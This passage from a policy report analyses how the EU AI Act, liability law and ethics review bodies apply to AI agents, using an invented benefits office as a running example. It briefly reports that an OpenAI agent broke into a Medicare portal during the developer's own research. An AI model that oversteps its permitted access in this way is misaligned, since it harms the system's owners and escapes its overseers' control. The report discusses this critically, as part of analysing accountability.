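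- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

Six months of logs would be enough for the claimant who complained in May about her March payment, but perhaps not for an appeal that takes a year. The office should therefore keep payment records for at least as long as claimants can contest a payment.

As a public body, the office would also need to assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions already apply.

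Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the two articles leave a gap, since providers must specify oversight measures but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry them out. This seems too pessimistic when the instructions are precise. If they require a caseworker to approve every payment above €500, an office that drops the approval is no longer using the agent according to its instructions. If they only recommend "appropriate human oversight", almost any oversight would satisfy them. The deployer's duty therefore depends largely on how specific the provider is, and a provider that writes vague instructions can be held responsible for less later.

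### Reporting incidents

Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and the most disruptive cases. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the authorities.

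One underpayment in the invented office would probably not count. If the agent wrongly refused every claimant with a foreign pension, that might count, because it could be unlawful discrimination. The office would notice the pattern only if someone compared the cases.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the duty to report depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, which is hard to establish when a model, several tools and the deployer's settings all contributed. The Act also requires a report when such a link is reasonably likely, which eases this problem somewhat. Providers must investigate, but Gardhouse and colleagues say that providers of high-risk systems have no specific duty to report what they find.

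OpenAI took twice as long to tell Services Australia about the break-in at the Medicare portal as the fifteen days Article 73 allows for a report. However, Article 73 requires a report to the authorities rather than to the people or organisations harmed, so a similar rule would not by itself have made OpenAI tell Services Australia sooner.

### Duties on the models underneath

Separate duties have applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. These developers must give system providers the information those providers need to meet their own obligations. Under the Act, developers of the most advanced models, which may pose systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

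The code of practice requires developers to evaluate a model when it is connected to tools, as it would be inside an agent, and not only on single questions. They must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model and repeat the assessment after adding safeguards. The code is voluntary, but the authorities presume that developers who follow it comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign.

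This helps a deployer only indirectly. The agent in the invented office could attach the wrong payslip even if its model had passed every test for systemic risk, because an error in a benefits claim is not a systemic risk.

### Is the Act built for agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues' broadest criticism is that the Act regulates discrete products, but an agent's risks depend on tools, permissions and surroundings that can change after release. Classification was already difficult before agents became common. In a March 2023 study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The Act was still a draft then, so the final text and later guidelines may have settled some of those cases.

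The criticism applies best to general-purpose agents. The hypothetical claims agent is high-risk because of its job, whichever model or tools it uses. But an office assistant that gains access to one more database each month could end up in high-risk use without anyone deciding that it should. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look at the environments where agents work and consider how contract, tort and financial law already govern those environments.

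They also describe a "many-hands problem", in which no single party knows enough to manage the whole risk. The model developer doesn't know how the office will use the agent, and the office can't inspect the model. Companies that supply only tools are neither system nor model providers, so the Act relies mainly on their contracts with system providers. In the claim 512 example, the document search could have caused the error even though its supplier had few direct duties under the Act. This is their most convincing criticism, because better guidance on the existing roles would not give the tool supplier its own duties.

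Gardhouse and colleagues' last major concern is that regulators see agents only intermittently. Providers of high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after sale, but the authorities rely largely on documents written before release and on periodic updates. They would prefer regulators to see continuously how agents behave, which would require many more specialists. The Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and senior technical staff there earned $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36, shortly before the Commission was due to gain powers to demand access to advanced models in August 2026.

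### The case for flexible and simpler rules

General wording can keep a law applicable when technology changes quickly. The law firm Steptoe's *AI Agents* describes the Act as technology-neutral, so it could cover agents even though most of it was written before they were widely used. A law that named particular designs might already be out of date. IMDA updated version 1.5 of its framework 16 days after publishing it, faster than a parliament could usually amend a statute.

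The Act also allows for change. The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and regularly assess whether the Act needs other changes (European Commission, 2025). Technical standards and codes can add detail that the Act leaves out. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this flexibility may help the rules keep up, but warn that companies may interpret vague requirements in their own favour and that industry has a large influence on the standards.

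The argument for simplification is mostly practical. The European Commission justified its amendments by saying that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems in implementing the Act. The standards for high-risk systems were also late. Without them, companies would have had to meet requirements such as an "appropriate level of accuracy" before knowing how to measure it. A smaller provider might have spent its money on legal advice instead of testing.

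The delay still disadvantages the people the rules protect. In the 16 months between the old and new dates, the invented office would decide about 350,000 claims over about 350 working days. Data protection and benefits law would still apply to those claims, but the Act would not yet require the office to assign competent overseers or keep logs. Postponing the rules until the standards exist is reasonable, but it doesn't address the criticism that the rules fit agents poorly, because the same rules will apply in December 2027 unless lawmakers change them again.

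### How much force other frameworks have

IMDA's framework is voluntary, so organisations cannot be fined for ignoring it. It covers practical matters that the AI Act leaves open, such as agent identities and how to audit approvals. Version 1.5 (May 2026) draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also works through voluntary guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on agent standards, including security and identity, in February 2026 and published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* in March. The University of California, Berkeley's *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2026) adapts NIST's general risk framework to agents but has no legal force of its own.

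California has binding rules on automated decision-making. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use this technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must notify people beforehand, explain on request how it works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who approved each decision within a few seconds would not meet that test. The rules cover businesses, so they would not apply to a public benefits office.

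| Instrument | Legal force | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk rules from December 2027 | Providers and deployers, public and private |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of compliance | Developers of general-purpose models |
| California's automated-decision rules | Binding from January 2027 | Businesses that make significant decisions about people |
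| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents |
| NIST's agent standards work | Voluntary | Developers and users of agents |
| Berkeley's profile | Voluntary | Developers and users of agents |

An organisation can make a voluntary framework legally binding by writing it into a contract. The hypothetical office could use its contract to require its provider to follow IMDA's testing advice, and the office could then claim compensation if the provider did not.

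### Who is liable for what an AI system says?

Individuals cannot sue under the AI Act, so anyone harmed must rely on other law. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee had admitted the chatbot's words were misleading.

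In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", as quoted by the legal software company Eve. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

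Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, see the ruling as a potential precedent for a duty of care. They argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound by contracts that its human agents sign. Otherwise, businesses could escape liability by replacing staff with software. Their argument is persuasive, but the ruling gives it limited support because it came from a small-claims tribunal that does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave advice. Willison (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court has since held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries, but that case also involved no action by an AI.

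### Who is liable for what an agent does?

The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, considered an agent's actions in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, and it sued under a federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law. In March 2026 a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop.

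The appeals court lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Amazon had argued that Perplexity should be held responsible for the assistant because Perplexity's servers directed each step. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which the judges took to mean a person or a company. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with its help. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

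The law firm Cooley writes in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that the decision may give AI developers some protection. The decision was a preliminary ruling on whether Amazon was likely to win, and it depended on the meaning of "access" in a law that courts interpret narrowly because it also creates crimes. The judges did not decide who would pay if the assistant bought the wrong item. Their reasoning also may not help a developer whose agent broke into a website during the developer's own research, as OpenAI's did in Australia, because no outside customer was directing the agent.

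Suppliers can face claims too. According to PYMNTS, a US court allowed discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The court did not rule that Workday had discriminated. California's AB 316 prevents developers and users of AI from escaping liability by blaming the technology. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm or that others share responsibility. They may also say that they could not have foreseen what the agent did, and good records of testing and monitoring would then be very important.

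The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the claimant whose payment was too small. She would rely on benefits law, which requires the office to pay her the correct amount even if it took every reasonable precaution.

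The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would let consumers choose whether a shopping agent must confirm every contract, only some or none. An agent whose provider earns money from a suggested purchase would always have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. The Irish law firm William Fry points out in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that the proposal leaves contract law to the member states. As a result, 27 legal systems would decide who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction.

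Hacker and Holweg (2026) suggest preventing some of these disputes by limiting what people may delegate. They propose a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks according to their risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Stopping a person's benefit payments would be a strong candidate for that list.

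## Who reviews augmented systems, when, and with what power

Courts mostly deal with harm after it has happened, but an ethical review can prevent some of it. Several kinds of body can review an augmented system like the one in the invented benefits office, where a caseworker uses a drafting assistant. Many of these bodies can only advise, and the most established kind might never hear about the assistant.

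### The tool that no committee sees

Universities, hospitals and some companies have research ethics committees, known in the US as institutional review boards. They can usually stop a study or require changes to it. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), these committees traditionally review research once, before it begins, and only if it involves human subjects. Many AI projects that use public or existing data are therefore exempt.

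Even when a US board reviews a project, under federal rules it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" (quoted in Knight, Shibani and Vincent, 2024, *Ethical AI governance*).

Suppose the invented office buys the drafting assistant and gives it to all its caseworkers. Because this is a purchase rather than research, no research committee has to approve it, even though it changes the caseworkers' jobs and how the office treats claimants. If a university then wanted to interview ten of those caseworkers about the assistant, it would probably need a research committee's approval, but the committee would review only the interviews, not the assistant itself.

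Some researchers think the existing committees are good enough. Knight and colleagues studied one institution's ethics applications for AI-related research and concluded that its committee model could deal with the issues. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Oxford workshop that reached a similar view but asked for faster and more flexible procedures. Both are reasonable arguments against creating separate committees for AI research, but they don't help the caseworkers or claimants, because nobody in the office is doing research.

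### Stanford makes the money wait

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to cover risks that research boards leave out. Applicants for grants from the university's AI institute must describe their project's risks to society and explain how its design will reduce them. After the institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each statement and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel either clears the project or asks the researchers to respond. The institute releases no money until this process is complete.

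Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) evaluated the review's first year in *ESR*. The panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the small projects, panel members raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design.

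One of the large projects involved AI tutoring systems. The panel asked how they could help teachers rather than replace them, and the team committed to designing them for use with a teacher in the room. A later reviewer could check whether it had done so. Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work. After two rounds of questions, it promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper it published. That promise is much weaker, because an employer who bought such a sensor could ignore the papers. The employer's use of the sensor would need a separate review.

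The survey results probably make the ESR look better than it is. Bernstein and colleagues designed the process they were evaluating, and they didn't know how much the researchers had thought about ethics beforehand. Some researchers had chosen this grant because of the review. In follow-up interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific change they had made to their project, though six others were at an early stage and expected the review to influence their work.

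By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, covering over $67 million in research funds, according to a submission by the AI institute Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. The institute still makes the final decision on each grant. The panel's recommendation is one of seven selection criteria in the call for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*. Researchers must also submit a final report on findings, impact and future plans, but the call doesn't specifically require them to report whether they kept the promises they made to the panel.

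### Advice to the West Midlands Police

West Midlands Police, in England, has a data laboratory that builds predictive tools. In 2019 the elected Police and Crime Commissioner, who oversees the force, set up a committee to review the laboratory's projects. Its members include academics, lay people and police representatives. The commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) describe its purpose as giving independent advice to the commissioner and the chief constable, who remain responsible for the decisions.

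The committee meets in private, but the commissioner publishes most of its papers, so outsiders can sometimes follow a disagreement in detail. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *26032020 EC Responses and Advice* (2020), a comment on a national analytics project suggested getting legal advice from outside the police. The project team replied that its advice came from the joint legal department of two forces, and that it did not see what a second opinion would add.

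*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) examines the committee through its documents and 26 interviews. Oswald chairs the committee and another researcher on the study is a member, so colleagues without such links analysed the interviews with committee members and the laboratory's staff.

They found several cases in which the committee's advice had consequences. One tool was supposed to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. A police interviewee recalled that its predictions were 54% accurate, and that the committee kept saying this was not good enough. The developers then found a coding error, and the true accuracy was much lower. The project ended, partly because of the committee's concerns. The laboratory also removed records of stop-and-searches in which officers had found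 nothing from another model.

That second model forecasts which known offenders will move on to more harmful crimes, and its later history shows the limits of a review before launch. An internal evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022 put its accuracy at 92%, but its precision, the share of flagged people who went on to such crimes, was only 38%. Both figures can be true because few offenders go on to such crimes. The published measures are consistent with a group of 1,000 offenders in which about 54 went on to serious crime and the model flagged 107, 41 correctly and 66 wrongly. Precision had fallen since the first tests, yet the minutes from November 2022 onwards contain no comment on the drop. The laboratory has since rebuilt the model, with better initial results. Its evaluation also suggested that offender managers made little use of the model.

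Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically recorded whether the force had followed each recommendation. There was also no clear procedure for bringing a tool back to the committee once it was in use. Senior officers did not always attend to explain how they would use a tool. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024), the chair is still asking whether a senior officer will attend future meetings.

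The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* gives more recent examples from the committee, which is now called an ethics panel. When the force planned a chatbot for non-emergency calls, panel members worried that callers would think they were talking to a person, and that the chatbot would not cope with language barriers or real emergencies. The force changed the design so that callers learn they are talking to software and can bypass it to reach a human. The panel was also concerned about errors in an algorithm for assessing stalking risks, and asked to see it again after further development. This is the panel's own account, but the chatbot changes are specific enough for outsiders to check.

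The panel had less effect on the force's use of Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant for office work. On 17 September 2025 it asked how the force would manage access to Copilot and whether officers would be trained. According to minutes quoted by the newspaper The JC, an assistant chief constable replied that a policy existed, that the force was still analysing training needs, and that training every officer would be very expensive. Weeks later, the force produced an intelligence report that helped justify banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

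Senior officers told MPs that AI was not to blame for the error. In January 2026 the chief constable corrected this, apologised and attributed the error to Copilot. The panel had asked a good question, but asking it did not require the force to finish the training before staff used the tool. Better training might not have prevented the error either, because someone still had to check that the match existed.

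### Axon's board and the armed drones

Axon, the US company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The following year the board advised against facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it.

In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings, a plan that went much further than the trial the board had rejected. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned in June, saying they had lost faith in the company as a responsible partner. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

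The board could influence Axon as long as the company was willing to listen. After that, the members' only sanction was to resign publicly, which they could do only once. The plan also drew wide criticism from outside the board, so it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed to the pause.

### Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's ethics committee saw a project on AI persuasion before it began, but couldn't enforce its advice. To test how persuasive AI could be, the university's researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over about four months on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some of the researchers' accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

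The committee had assessed the plan a year earlier and considered it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not tell participants, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The university later said the committee's assessments were recommendations and not legally binding.

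According to the moderators, the researchers also changed the experiment after the review without consulting the committee again. They had planned to use arguments based on general values, but switched to arguments tailored to personal details that a model had inferred about each user. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and the university announced a stricter review process.

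### What Article 27 requires

Organisations can also assess their own systems. Under the GDPR, they must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people. If a high risk remains despite their safeguards, they must consult the data protection authority, which can prohibit the processing.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers other rights, such as non-discrimination. Deployers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III must carry one out if they are public bodies or private organisations that provide public services. So must any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for managing critical infrastructure are exempt.

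The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how human oversight will work;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it if any of these points change. The assessment can build on a data protection assessment or on earlier assessments of similar uses. Like the other high-risk rules for Annex III systems, this duty applies from December 2027.

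The invented office is a public body, so it would have to carry out an assessment if its drafting assistant counted as high-risk. An assistant that drafts decisions on who is entitled to benefits would probably count as high-risk. One that only improved the wording after a caseworker had decided might be exempt under Article 6. If the office later switched on a feature that drafts decisions, it would then have to carry out an assessment.

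The deployer writes the Article 27 assessment, so it is not an independent review. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but doesn't have to wait for its approval. The Act's recitals suggest involving affected groups and independent experts, but Article 27 doesn't require this. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The assessment would make the office think about claimants with irregular earnings, for example, but the managers who want the assistant could also decide whether the risk to those claimants is acceptable.

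### What a works council can block

In some countries, employees have more power than most ethics committees. In Germany, a company needs the agreement of its staff-elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. Public offices have staff councils under separate laws. The AI Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

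A drafting assistant can easily become a monitoring tool. The invented office's log of review times and corrections helps it audit its reviewers, but the log would also let managers rank caseworkers by speed. A staff council could agree to the log on condition that managers see only figures for whole teams.

However, a council represents the staff, whose interests may differ from those of claimants. Caseworkers might welcome an assistant that halves their workload even if it makes refusal letters harder to understand. The office would need someone else to consider the claimants' interests.

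### Comparing the routes

| Route | Trigger | Independence | Power to refuse | Publicity | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | Research on people | Mostly colleagues at the same institution | Usually, but Zurich's could only advise | Usually little | Mainly self-reports and complaints |
| Stanford's ESR | Grant application | Academics from several departments | Can delay funding, but the funder decides | Combined results | Planned through annual grant reports |
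| Company board (Axon) | The company consults it | Outside experts chosen by the company | None | Some reports, and the resignations | Up to the company |
| Public advisory committee (West Midlands) | The police present a project | Outside experts and police representatives | None | Most papers and advice | No clear procedure in 2024 |
| Article 27 assessment | First use of certain high-risk systems | None, as the deployer writes it | None | Summary from public authorities | Update when facts change |
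| German works council | Technology that can monitor staff | Elected by staff | Yes, subject to conciliation | Usually little | Depends on the agreement |

The routes can complement each other. The invented office can't avoid triggering Article 27 by calling the assistant a purchase, but the article doesn't provide an independent reviewer. A committee like the one in the West Midlands could serve in that role and review the office's assessment before launch. The staff council could separately negotiate how the office uses data about caseworkers.

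### Four points at which to review

Reviewing a system once, before anyone has used it, misses problems that appear later. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommends several stages of review for high-risk research. The invented office could review its drafting assistant at four points:

1. **Proposal.** Reviewers see the plan before the office signs a contract, while it can still choose another product or none. One Stanford researcher couldn't act on the panel's comments about data collection because the project had already collected its data.
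2. **Pilot.** Reviewers set conditions for a small trial, such as 50 claims a day for four weeks, and decide beforehand which results would stop it. They then see the results for all 1,000 claims, including any that the team considers untypical.
3. **Launch.** Reviewers check whether the team met their conditions and whether the office will use the assistant as it did in the pilot. If caseworkers had 20 minutes per draft in the pilot and will have five from now on, the pilot says little about how well they will check the drafts.
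4. **Set intervals.** The first review after launch should come early, because the office decides about 20,000 claims in a month and 250,000 in a year. It could take place after one month, the next after six, and later ones every year.

The next review should also happen sooner if the tool is given a new purpose or if a change, such as a new model or a new group of claimants, requires new tests. Under this rule, the Zurich researchers would have had to return to the committee before they personalised their arguments. In the invented office, the provider could send its update notices directly to the reviewers.

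Not every tool needs all four reviews. Participants in the Oxford workshop warned that committees might be too strict with a project just because it involves AI. Oxford already sends low-risk research to a small group, often the committee's chair and secretariat, and high-risk research to the full committee. The invented office could likewise let one reviewer clear a tool that transcribes staff meetings.

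### Is review slow, or only decorative?

Review does cause delays. A police interviewee in the study by Oswald and colleagues complained that the laboratory had finished tools that were going unused because staff were waiting for the committee's permission, even though the committee had no authority to give or withhold it. Such delays can do harm if a tool would have helped people, but quick approval of the violence prediction tool could have put faulty software into use.

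The delays can also be short. Stanford's panel cleared 25 of the 35 small projects in its first year without asking for a response. In the 2026 round, the institute planned to complete both the scientific and ethical reviews in about three months, between the application deadline on 18 August and the announcement of results in November. A committee that meets only every three months, as the one in the West Midlands did, would struggle to keep up with an assistant that is updated monthly by its provider. The Oxford workshop suggested rapid reviews and a list of specialists committees could call on. In the invented office, the chair and one specialist could decide on small updates within a week and leave larger changes to the full committee.

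The criticism that review is only for show has more support. Axon announced a project just after its board had opposed a milder version, and Zurich's researchers ignored important parts of their committee's advice. But the police did change their chatbot, and the tutoring project at Stanford accepted a limit on its design, so reviewers without a veto can still change a system. These cases don't show whether reviewed systems do less harm, because nobody compared them with similar unreviewed systems.

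Stanford's researchers had to answer the panel before they received any money, while Axon could go ahead regardless. An organisation without grants to withhold could create similar pressure by requiring a project's manager to answer each recommendation in writing, and publishing the answers before launch. One member of the West Midlands committee told Oswald and colleagues that they hoped its advice made a difference but couldn't see whether it did. A public list of answers would have let that member see this, with little extra work.

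When reviewers think an organisation should not use a system at all, they need more than a written answer, because a determined manager can always write one. The invented office should let its reviewers block the launch of tools that affect whether people receive an income. Only someone senior to the project's manager should be able to overrule them, and that person should have to publish the reasons.

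## What an ethical review of an augmented system should cover

Reviewers who can block a tool need to know what would justify blocking it. They do better with questions, provided they decide beforehand what evidence would answer each one and which answer would stop the project. A list of values such as fairness and autonomy is little help, because almost any project team can claim to respect them.

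*Ethical Guidance for Research with a Potential for Human Enhancement* (Erden and Brey, 2021) takes a similar approach. Erden and Brey wrote it for ethics reviews in Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and based it on SIENNA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies. It gives their own views, not the European Commission's. Under the guidance, researchers look for ethical problems while writing their proposal. If a problem would rule the project out, they have to change the design or abandon the project. They make a fuller assessment when the work starts, update it as the work proceeds, and check that their safeguards are effective.

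The guidance's procedure suits the drafting assistant in the hypothetical benefits office, although the guidance focuses on changes to the body, such as implants and drugs, and was not written for tools like this one.

### What is the tool for, and who does which part?

Suppose claimants in the invented office wait 30 days for a decision, and for 25 of those days the office is waiting for missing payslips. A tool that drafts letters faster will hardly shorten the wait, but a clearer request for payslips might. Reviewers should ask for a record of how long each stage takes and a trial of the simplest alternative.

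Kühler, Wagner and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Proposal for an ethical framework for human enhancement* that researchers should establish an enhancement's benefits before they proceed. They also want the effects on society to count for more than in medical research, because an enhancement lacks the overriding benefit that a treatment can bring to a patient. An office tool also lacks that overriding benefit, so reviewers should reject it if managers can't name a benefit to claimants or staff that a simpler change wouldn't bring.

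They also need to know what the caseworker does. If the assistant both summarises the file and drafts the decision, she may check the draft only against the summary and miss an error that appears in both, such as a misread payslip. The project team should state who opens the documents, establishes the facts, applies the rules and writes the reasons. Reviewers should then watch a few caseworkers at work, since people often skip steps in a written procedure. The project should not go ahead if the office could refuse a claim without anyone opening the original documents.

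### Can the caseworker afford to disagree?

A caseworker may have the authority to change any draft but lack the time to do it. Suppose the project plan for the invented office allows 20 minutes per claim, but the staffing plan cuts the number of caseworkers from 72 to 24. If each caseworker spends seven hours a day on claims, together they have 168 hours a day for 1,000 claims, or about ten minutes per claim. The staffing plan is better evidence of how much time caseworkers will have than the 20 minutes in the project plan.

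Targets can indirectly penalise caseworkers for disagreeing with the system's drafts. With 24 caseworkers, each would have to finish about 42 claims a day. If correcting a bad draft takes 15 minutes longer than signing it, a caseworker who corrects six spends an extra 90 minutes, in which she could have signed nine other drafts.

A caseworker also needs information she can interpret. Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, ask how a soldier should interpret a "59% chance of attack". A caseworker who sees "87% confidence" beside a draft has the same problem unless someone tells her how often drafts with that score are wrong.

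Reviewers should read the staffing plan, the performance targets and the disciplinary rules, and interview caseworkers without their managers present. They should refuse approval if caseworkers will have less time for each case than a careful check took in a trial, or if corrections count against the person who makes them.

### What does the tool reveal about the people using it?

Managers could use the assistant's log to monitor caseworkers, so the project team should list everything the tool records, along with why it is recorded, who can see it and when the office deletes it. Reviewers can check the list by logging in with a line manager's account. They should also check whether the contract lets the provider reuse the data.

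Because hurried caseworkers miss errors, managers might want to track their eyes by webcam to confirm that they read each draft. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, covers eye-tracking data if someone could use it to infer a person's mental state. Smedley (2025) reports that the Recommendation also warns against workplace uses that monitor productivity or profile employees. It guides national policy and does not bind the office directly, but reviewers can still apply its reasoning. The office could instead plant errors in drafts to test whether caseworkers catch them, which requires no filming.

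Reviewers should reject a tool if it works only by giving managers a continuous record of each person, or if managers intend to use its data for discipline without the staff's agreement.

### Can a claimant understand and challenge the decision?

The AI Act wouldn't require the office to tell claimants about its drafting assistant, but reviewers can require it. A claimant who knows about the assistant may think to check whether it misread her payslip.

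The office should test its letters by asking about ten claimants to explain in their own words why they were refused and what they could do next. The reasons in a letter must also be the ones the caseworker relied on. If she only skimmed a fluent paragraph, it may justify the decision well without giving her actual reasons.

Whoever hears an appeal should start from the original documents, since the assistant's draft could mislead a second reader too. News of successful appeals also has to reach the people who maintain the assistant. Under Robodebt, an appeal could clear one person's debt while the faulty rule continued to produce others. The assistant should not launch if appeals return to the caseworker who signed the letter, or if the person who hears them can't change the result.

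### Are the signed decisions fair?

A review should test the final decisions for bias as well as the assistant's drafts, because caseworkers change the drafts. Suppose auditors in the invented office examine 300 claims from people with regular earnings and 300 from people with irregular earnings. The assistant's draft is wrong in 30 claims in each group. But irregular earnings take longer to check, and caseworkers correct only 9 of the wrong drafts in that group, compared with 24 in the other. The office therefore wrongly decides 7% of claims from people with irregular earnings and 2% of claims from people with regular earnings.

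Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size in samples of 300, though it could with 100 in each group. Caseworkers can also reduce bias in the assistant's drafts or introduce errors into correct ones. Reviewers therefore need both the drafts and the signed decisions, sorted by group, and a correct answer for each case that auditors worked out without seeing either. If a group fares worse with the assistant than it did with unaided caseworkers, reviewers should not let the office use the assistant for that group, even if the average improves.

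### Could the office manage without it?

The provider may raise its price or go out of business, and any online service can fail for a day. Suppose 400 of the day's claims are urgent and a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide one by hand. In seven hours, 24 caseworkers could decide 336 claims, which is too few, and 48 could decide 672, if they still work as fast as they used to.

The simplest way to find out whether the office can work without the assistant is to switch it off for a morning. If the office couldn't handle urgent claims during an outage, reviewers should block the launch. Measuring the loss of skill takes longer and needs a comparison with people who work unaided. Managers should also show how caseworkers will keep in practice and how new recruits, who may never have decided a claim alone, will learn.

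### Who would take the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

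The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, had more information. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At extreme angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Elish accepts that the pilots knew enough to recover, but argues that the system had made it hard for them to use that knowledge.

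By contrast, the press blamed the computer when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. Its display had indicated to technicians that the machine had not delivered the dose. Elish suggests that timing also mattered, because the public learned of these accidents only after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

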